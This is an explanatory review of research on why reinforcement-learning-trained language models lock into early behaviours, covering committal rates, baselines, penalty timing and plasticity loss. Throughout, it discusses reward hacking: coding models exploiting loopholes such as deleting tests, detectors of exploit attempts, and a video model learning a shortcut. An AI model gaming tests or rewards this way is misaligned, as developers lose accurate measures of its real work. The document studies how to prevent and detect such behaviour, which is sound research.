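Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this difference with the committal rate. They imagine that the policy samples the same action a at every update and ask how fast the probability of everything else shrinks. If πₜ(a) is the probability of a after t updates, the committal rate is

κ(a) = the largest α for which tᵅ · (1 − πₜ(a)) stays bounded

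The rate is the supremum of the values of α for which the probability of all other actions shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. A rate of 1 means that this probability shrinks like 1/t, and a rate of 2 means that it shrinks like 1/t². Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1. Natural policy gradient without any correction has an infinite rate, because the probability shrinks exponentially.

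Their main theorem is that a method can be certain to reach the best policy (with probability 1) only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every suboptimal action it might sample. A numerical example shows why. If the chance of sampling a different action at update t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of sampling only one action for n updates is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero, so the policy is certain to try another action eventually. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the product never falls below one half, so at least half of all runs could repeat the same action forever.

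A low committal rate is not enough by itself, because a method that never changes the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. The theorem also assumes that each action always earns the same reward, which is not true of most coding tasks.

Mei and colleagues also prove that if a method can converge faster than 1/t but cannot tell in advance which action is best, it must sometimes settle on the wrong one. They regard popular methods such as PPO as descendants of natural policy gradient and conclude that researchers who use them will always need to try several seeds.

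The proposed remedy is to train several policies independently and keep the best one. In the hand-worked example, three runs would all miss exploit B only about 2% of the time. But a developer who keeps the run with the highest training reward would select for the exploit. To keep a compliant run, the developer needs to measure real task performance.

### Two baselines with the same noise

In the example, training reinforced honest work whenever the policy sampled it, because the reward was positive. Most methods avoid this by subtracting a number called a baseline from each reward. With a baseline of 0.8, honest work would count as −0.2 and exploit B as +0.2, so every sample would move the policy towards B.

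A baseline doesn't change the average update, and researchers usually choose one to reduce the variance of individual updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that the choice of baseline also has another important effect. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so they could compare two baselines with the same variance by choosing one above the variance-minimising value and one equally far below it.

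Their test had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with about 0.6% of its probability on the best action, 12% on the second and 88% on the one with no reward. This resembles a policy just after a penalty, when exploit A earns nothing, honest work earns 0.7 and a rare exploit B earns 1. They ran natural policy gradient 15 times with each baseline. Some runs with the lower baseline settled permanently on the 0.7 action. Every run with the higher baseline reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly.

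A low baseline makes most rewards count as positive, so the policy repeats whatever it has just done, whereas a high one makes most rewards count as negative and pushes the policy to try something else. In a simpler test with two actions and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worse action, and the share was higher with larger step sizes.

Chung and colleagues also proved that the variance-minimising baseline can be too low. In a three-action problem like the one above, natural policy gradient with this baseline can converge to a suboptimal action whatever the step size. Any baseline between the best and second-best rewards guarantees convergence to the best action, despite noisier updates, but designers rarely know those two rewards in advance.

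The effect also appeared in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and one worth 1 in the furthest room. With the lowest baseline, agents' behaviour quickly became less varied, and they ended up unable to reach any goal. Agents with higher baselines did better but did not fully converge to the best route.

### How an average baseline restores convergence

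*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, a 2023 paper by members of both groups, offers a more practical solution. It proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 if the baseline is the policy's own average reward. The error shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of updates. When rewards are noisy, the proof also needs a step size that shrinks as the policy settles.

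The baseline works by weakening the updates that would lock in a habit. When the policy almost always does honest work, its expected reward J is nearly equal to the reward for honest work, so another honest sample hardly changes the policy. This lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1. The variance of the updates can still grow without limit, so reduced variance can't explain the improvement.

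GRPO subtracts an estimate of the same baseline, the average reward of a group of rollouts. Lucky samples alone should therefore be less likely to trap a language model permanently than the first results suggested. But we can infer little from the guarantee about a run of normal length. In one simulation in the 2023 paper, the policy had 20 actions and started with 88% of its probability on the second-best. The rewards were very noisy, averaging 0.97 for the best action and 0.95 for the second-best. The policy took about eight million updates to leave the second-best action.

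### Training that favours problems already solved

Language models share parameters across problems, so early success on one problem can affect what a model does on others. To study this, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Single-attempt accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, rose steadily. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell below its initial level after about 300 updates and kept falling.

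To find out why, they sampled four answers to each training problem from the starting model and tracked how later updates changed the probability of the correct ones. Learning to solve one set of problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct answers to others, an effect they call negative interference. Pairs of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with stronger interference also had larger drops in pass@128.

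On most of the problems that improved, the starting model already gave correct answers a high probability. Correct answers had started out less likely on the problems that got worse. Rare correct answers seldom appear in a batch, so successes on easier problems dominate the updates and can make the rare answers even less likely.

Qwen2.5-Math models can solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more successful on the training problems, and training shifted the model towards it. This made some problems in the Minerva benchmark harder to solve, because code had been more successful there. Similarly, if honest work succeeds on most of a penalised coding model's training problems, the model might settle on it even for problems where exploit B would earn more. If B succeeded more often during training, the model could learn to use B even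 where honest work would earn more.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Minerva rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. A problem counts as unsolvable here if none of 256 attempts produces a correct answer. On a 2024 mathematics contest, however, the same model solved more problems than before even with a large number of attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced the effect by training only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and by making the model keep imitating the starting model's answers. The resulting model reached 30.4% accuracy and 71.7% pass@256 on Minerva. Training only on problems the model usually gets wrong would be risky in an environment with loopholes, because an exploit has its largest advantage where honest work fails. The imitation could also preserve any exploits that the starting model already used.

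### Separating luck from the starting point

Comparing runs with different seeds shows how much chance matters, but not how much the starting model does. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the two by training different checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later. After 500 updates, their results differed, although neither checkpoint had influenced the data it trained on. Each result summarises 16 runs.

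Random rewards don't favour an exploit, so this experiment can't show which starting points lead to cheating, but it does show that identical experience can change two versions of a model differently. Khalifa and colleagues provide more direct evidence about exploits. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero throughout the run.

### When the penalty begins

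The effect of a penalty also depends on the policy's habits when the penalty begins. Suppose exploits A and B both earn 1, honest work earns 0.6, and designers plan a penalty that will cut A's reward to 0.1. Until the penalty begins, training lowers the logit for honest work because it scores below average, but hardly changes B's logit because B earns the same as A. B and honest work both become rarer as A spreads, but honest work declines much faster.

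The table compares an early penalty with one that begins about 400 time units later, where a time unit is one update with a step size of 1. The last two columns show how fast each logit rises when the penalty starts, calculated with exact gradients.

| Start of penalty | Exploit A | Honest work | Exploit B | Push on honest work | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.044 | 0.008 |
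| Late | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.18% | 0.0015 | 0.0017 |

If the penalty starts early, honest work takes over first, and B replaces it only after a plateau. If the same penalty starts late, B's logit rises faster from the first update, and B takes over without a period of honest work. The late penalty also acts more slowly, because both alternatives to A have become rare by then.

This result depends on B earning as much as A before the penalty. If B earned less than honest work, waiting would favour honest work. Shared parameters could also make B rise along with A.

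Penalties that respond to observed exploits tend to start late. Baldo and colleagues accept a new penalty only if the proposing model finds the habit in at least two of 16 groups, with two answers sampled from each. If answers are independent, a habit that appears in 1% of answers meets this condition in about 4% of checks, and one that appears in 10% meets it in about 84%. Earlier penalties might have removed the common habits that persisted in their counselling runs, but those habits may have been harder to remove for other reasons. Testing this would require starting the same penalty at different times in otherwise identical runs.

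Designers can act sooner by penalising exploit attempts that fail. If a model deletes a test but another test still catches the bug, the attempt earns nothing and is easy to overlook. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 173,561 coding solutions by Qwen3-8B, marking separately whether the model tried a shortcut and whether it succeeded. They trained detectors on 133,009 of these solutions and tested them on the rest. On tasks where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits scored an exploit attempt as more suspicious than honest work on the same problem between 13% and 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Training on attempts raised the rate to at least 96%.

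When Jiang and colleagues used their detector as a strong penalty in GRPO, it cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. Successful exploits also lost reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from catching failed attempts early.

### Confining updates to trusted directions

Another way to keep early habits in place is to restrict how training can change the network. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a clean run with one that learned to exploit a loophole. For each weight matrix, they identified the direction that accounted for the largest share of the change. In the clean run, this direction stayed similar between updates 20 and 80, with an average similarity of around 0.8 (1 means identical). In the exploiting run, the average was about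 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

They then trained a fresh model to imitate clean examples for a small number of steps and recorded the main directions of change. During reinforcement learning, they removed every part of the gradient outside those directions. The trusted directions came from this short imitation training, not from a complete clean reinforcement learning run.

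The test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary training, the visible reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 updates as the model learned the exploit. The model had not reached this stage by update 200 with five or ten trusted directions, or by update 400 with one. True performance, measured without the loophole, fell to zero after two passes through the data under ordinary training, but stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 with trusted directions.

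Deng and colleagues describe the result as a delay. Whether the restriction could prevent the exploit depends on how much of the push towards it lies within the trusted directions. If a tenth of that push remains, an exploit that normally takes 50 updates might take about 500, and a test that stops at 400 would end before it appeared. If none remains, small updates could not strengthen the exploit while the restriction lasts, though it could still appear once developers lift the restriction. Longer runs would help tell these cases apart. The evidence so far is preliminary and comes from one small model and one kind of loophole.

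Delaying the exploit can still be enough if training ends before it appears. Using fewer directions suppresses the exploit more but leaves the model less room to learn the task, so designers would have to choose the number carefully.

### What can undo an early choice

Longer training can undo an early choice, much as it ended the flat stretch in the robot-sorting experiment, but it hardly changed Wong and colleagues' easy runs. It could also help a compliant model find the exploit, unless the network has by then lost some of its ability to learn.

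An entropy bonus also discourages the policy from committing to one behaviour, but in the grid puzzles it either changed nothing or made the text incoherent. A more reliable method in simple problems is to sample some actions from a separate policy that gives every action a minimum probability. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, as long as the minimum doesn't shrink too fast. Using this method on a compliant model would mean deliberately continuing to show it examples of exploit B.

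Many language-model runs also include a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a copy of the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each behaviour a probability proportional to

π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

where π_ref(a) is its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference uses exploit B once for every 3,000 honest attempts, B earns 0.4 more than honest work, and β is 0.1. The exponential factor then favours B by about 55 to 1, so the best policy uses B a little under 2% of the time.

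If developers make this new policy the reference and retrain, the same factor applies again. The best policy then uses B about half the time, and about 98% of the time after another reset. Resetting the reference can therefore undo compliance that the KL penalty was helping to maintain. With a very small β, such as the 0.001 in Deng and colleagues' experiment, the penalty hardly limits the final policy, so resets make little difference to which behaviour is best.

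Resetting the reference policy can also make an early choice last longer. If B has fallen to one in 300,000 rollouts, the original reference still pulls it back towards one in 3,000, but replacing that reference with a copy of the current policy removes the pull. The pull may be too weak to matter anyway, because the gradient multiplies it by B's current probability. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty does little to protect answers that the policy has almost stopped giving.

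## When a network loses the ability to change

Longer training or a late penalty can undo an early habit only if the network can still learn from new data. This ability is called plasticity, and its loss doesn't have to be permanent. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) count a network as having lost plasticity if it can't optimise its objective as well as a freshly initialised network could.

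A network that has lost plasticity learns poorly even though it receives examples of a better behaviour and has room to improve. This distinguishes it from a policy that never samples exploit B, which lacks those examples, and from one at a local optimum, which has no nearby improvement to make.

Researchers can test for loss of plasticity by training a fresh network on the same data. If the fresh network learns, the old one did not fail for lack of data. The old network could still be at a local optimum, because the fresh one starts from different weights. Researchers can then train a copy of the old network on an unrelated task. The copy should learn slowly if the network has lost plasticity, but not if it was only at a local optimum in the first task.

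### What changes inside the network

One proposed cause of this loss is inactive units. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function, which is often zero for any negative sum. If a unit's sum is negative for every input, its output is always zero and no gradient reaches its weights. It stays inactive unless changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. Lyle and colleagues also describe units whose sums are always positive. These still pass gradients on but act as linear functions, so the network can represent fewer functions.

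A network may also lose the ability to change as its weights grow. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, lists several ways large weights may do harm, such as pushing units into the flat parts of their activation functions and changing the effective learning rate. Many networks rescale the signals between layers, so the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the weights. An update of length 0.01 changes weights of length 1 by 1%, but weights of length 10 by only 0.1%.

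A network's representation can also come to use fewer dimensions. The last hidden layer represents each situation as a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. If nearly all the variation in those numbers lies along two or three directions, the network cannot easily distinguish situations or respond differently to them.

Over-confident outputs slow learning because a nearly certain softmax policy barely changes when its logits change. They also make rollouts less varied, so the model can explore too little.

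The last proposed cause is the shape of the loss landscape, or how the training loss varies with the parameters. In a sharp landscape, the loss curves steeply in some directions. Near a minimum, each update of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 1,000, training is unstable unless the step size is below 0.002. At that limit, halving the error along a direction with a curvature of 0.01 would take about 35,000 updates.

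Researchers still disagree about why networks lose the ability to learn new tasks. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that networks had lost most of their directions of meaningful curvature before they failed to learn new tasks. They argue that the other proposed causes are aspects of this collapse. Lyle and colleagues instead treat several causes as independent, because preventing one can leave another in place. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) reports that none of the earlier explanations held in every setting it examined.

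### Agents that failed to learn from good data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that too much training on early data can spoil the rest of a run. They had an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

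They also trained an agent with nine updates per step instead of the usual one, and it performed poorly. A new agent with fresh networks quickly approached the best possible performance when given the first agent's stored experience. In a pole-balancing task, another failing agent had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts without learning from them. Exploration had produced useful data in both cases.

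The remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network's weights to random values while keeping the stored experience. The average score over the middle half of results rose from 0.38 to 0.48 on 26 Atari games. On simulated control tasks, it rose from 501 to 656 with one algorithm and from 569 to 762 with another. Agents recovered quickly after each reset because they could relearn from the stored experience, and emptying the store made performance much worse. GRPO normally trains on fresh rollouts and keeps no store, so resets would be harder to use on a language model.

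*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) studied networks learning one task after another, where each task was to distinguish two kinds of picture. In an earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

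They also used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. With constant friction, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, but by 20 million it was failing in every episode and most of the network's units were inactive.

Two remedies largely preserved the ant's ability to learn: L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units at each step. Used alone, L2 regularisation kept the weights so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour.

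Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, studied how PPO fails. The number of dimensions in the policy's representation fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight set-ups with simulated robots. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. It collapsed sooner with more updates on each batch of data.

PPO stops reinforcing an action in a given situation once its probability has changed by a set proportion. But if the representation has shrunk to one dimension, an update for one situation also shifts the policy in all the others, including those that have already reached the limit. After the collapse, the policy chose almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation. Penalising large changes in the representation prevented the collapse in two of the games.

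These agents lost their useful behaviour as well as their ability to learn. If a penalised model failed in the same way, it would also stop solving problems, so its compliance would not be useful. However, Moalla and colleagues tested small networks without the normalisation layers that language models use.

### Larger models lose plasticity later

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting vocabulary embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages, and measured how fast its errors fell. They discarded the copy afterwards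 so that the main model never learned Vietnamese.

At first, experience with other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually, every model began to learn it more slowly than before. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. The researchers fitted this starting point, or onset, with the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

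where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts an onset after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For one with 7 billion, it predicts about 9 trillion. Larger models last longer in total but lose plasticity after fewer tokens per parameter, about 1,300 for the 7-billion model compared with 1,800 for the smaller one.

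The 7-billion-parameter model in the prediction is 22 times larger than any in the experiment. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) provides some outside support. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, that study found that billion-parameter models fine-tuned less well after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but found no consistent decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion.

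A model learns Vietnamese best at the onset of decline, so a model just past it still learns well. The 314-million-parameter model improved on its first-cycle result by more than 1.5% before declining. The formula predicts when this gradual decline starts, but a model might need much more training before it could no longer respond to a penalty.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of language were not necessary for the decline. None of the suspected causes explained every case. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity without a steady rise in inactive units. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight size fell for a dozen cycles while learning got worse.

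### Too much imitation before reinforcement learning

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a loss of plasticity that occurs with far less data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate example solutions to mathematics problems, with either 2 or 32 passes through the examples, and then trained both versions with GRPO. The table shows average scores on mathematics and general benchmarks for these two versions and a third, which they moved partway back towards the original model before GRPO.

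| Starting model | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then restored | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The heavily trained model started ahead of the other model but finished behind it. Its weights had moved much further from the original model, with sharp spikes in a few places. During GRPO, it had larger gradients than the other model, but its weights changed less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues link this to a sharp loss landscape.

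Its outputs were also much more certain. Their average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the next token, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 passes. If every step were a choice between two tokens, the less likely one would have a probability of about 0.4% in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

The cause is harder to identify because a very certain model produces less varied rollouts, so GRPO may have had fewer good answers to reinforce. Training both models on the same rollouts would help distinguish a shortage of good answers from a reduced ability to learn.

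The restoration method, Rejuvenation, first averages the weights of the heavily trained model with those of the original model. It then finds the neurons that contribute most to the over-confident outputs and restores their original values. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, which accounts for most of the recovery. The large gain in the table partly reflects a low starting score, since the restored model finished only half a point above the one trained for 2 passes.

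The results were less clear for Qwen3-8B on simulated customer-service tasks. After reinforcement learning, the over-trained model scored lower than the moderately trained one on retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3) but higher on airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1).

### What a rigid network would do under a penalty

Suppose a model has settled into doing the task without exploits after a penalty on exploit A, and then loses plasticity. Even if it occasionally samples exploit B and earns more reward, the updates may do little to make B more common. The model would keep avoiding exploits, but it would also be slow to learn better ways of doing the task.

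The same rigidity could preserve exploit A if the model loses plasticity before the penalty begins. For example, if 32 epochs of training on example answers that include cheating left a model almost certain to cheat, a later penalty might change its behaviour very slowly, even if honest answers sometimes appeared in its rollouts.

None of these studies tests either prediction by measuring a model's plasticity and then penalising an exploit. The closest experiment, in Xu's *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026), varies when a penalty starts. Xu used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos, and the model learned to answer without following the order of events. Xu measured this shortcut by shuffling the frames and counting how often the answer stayed the same. The share of unchanged answers rose from about 0.75 to 0.91, mostly between updates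 16 and 24.

Xu then took copies of the model from before, during and after this rise and trained each for 50 updates, penalising correct answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. The share of unchanged answers fell to 0.60 when the penalty began before the rise and to between 0.74 and 0.78 when it began during the rise. It stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when the penalty began after the rise.

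This looks like a network that has become harder to change, but Xu did not measure plasticity, and there are other explanations. The late copy started about 0.15 higher, which accounts for part of the gap. A late penalty can also act slowly on a fully plastic policy, because alternatives to the exploit are rare by then. In another run, Xu applied the same penalty from the beginning, and the share still rose to 0.89 before falling to about 0.67 within 150 updates. The fall shows that the model could still abandon a strong shortcut, and the rise shows that an early penalty did not always prevent the shortcut from forming.

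Accuracy fell from 0.82 without the penalty to 0.61 with it. Xu attributes the fall to the loss of answers that had depended on the shortcut, but the reward may also have contributed. A correct answer in the right format earned 1, and the penalty reduced this to 0 if shuffling made no difference. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, so the model could earn more by answering wrongly than by giving a correct answer that was penalised.

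Other experiments suggest that models can remain flexible. Beigi and colleagues' model soon stopped most of its cheating when trained with an honest reward. Khalifa and colleagues' penalties also worked after imitation training, although on a model that still rarely cheated.

A direct test would start with models that use exploit A equally often but have had different amounts of imitation training. The experimenter would apply the same penalty to each on the same rollouts, and measure how fast each model learned an unrelated task. If the models that were slowest on the unrelated task also kept the exploit longest, loss of plasticity would be a likely cause of the exploit's persistence.

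If exploit B stays rare even after an experimenter adds rewarded examples of it to a compliant model's training, the unrelated task would also help explain why. A model that has learned to avoid tampering in general should learn that task normally, but one that has lost plasticity should struggle with it too.

### Short runs, resets and larger models

Fine-tuning runs may be too short for this loss of ability to matter. Wong and colleagues' extended runs produced about 200,000 rollouts, which would be 200 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each. For a 4-billion-parameter model like theirs, the formula from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predicts that the loss begins at about 5.7 trillion tokens, more than 20,000 times as many.

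The comparison is rough because the formula describes training on ordinary text. A model may also have lost some plasticity during pretraining. Repeating a small set of examples can do damage much sooner, as happened with the model trained for 32 passes. But Liu and colleagues chose that number to test an extreme case, and they didn't use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. For a short run that starts from a moderately trained model, rare samples or a weak incentive are more likely than a loss of plasticity to explain lasting compliance.

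Sudden changes in the training data may also make a network lose the ability to change faster. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels for pictures and replaced some of the labels at intervals. The total number of replacements was the same in every condition, but replacing 10% at a time led to a much faster decline than replacing 1% at a time, which did little harm. A penalty on an exploit that appears in 85% of rollouts changes the reward for most of the data at once, so introducing the penalty earlier, while the exploit is still rare, might be less disruptive. But the label experiment used many changes, so its result may not apply to a single penalty.

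Developers can also restore plasticity or protect it in advance. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. Models trained with more weight decay than usual did better after fine-tuning on a range of tasks, including one designed to make answers less harmful, even though some of them had looked worse at the end of pretraining. Larger models should also stay plastic for longer, but the formula predicts that they too will eventually reach the onset if developers train them on proportionally more text.

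Restoring plasticity would change a penalised model's behaviour as well as its ability to learn. Rejuvenation moves the weights back towards the original model, so it could weaken an exploit learned from example answers. It could equally weaken compliance learned from a penalty, and leave the model better able to learn exploit B. With the resets that Nikishin and colleagues used, the outcome would depend on the stored experience. If the store still held rollouts of exploit A with their old rewards, the agent would learn A again after each reset. Designers would therefore have to recalculate those rewards with the penalty included before resetting the agent.
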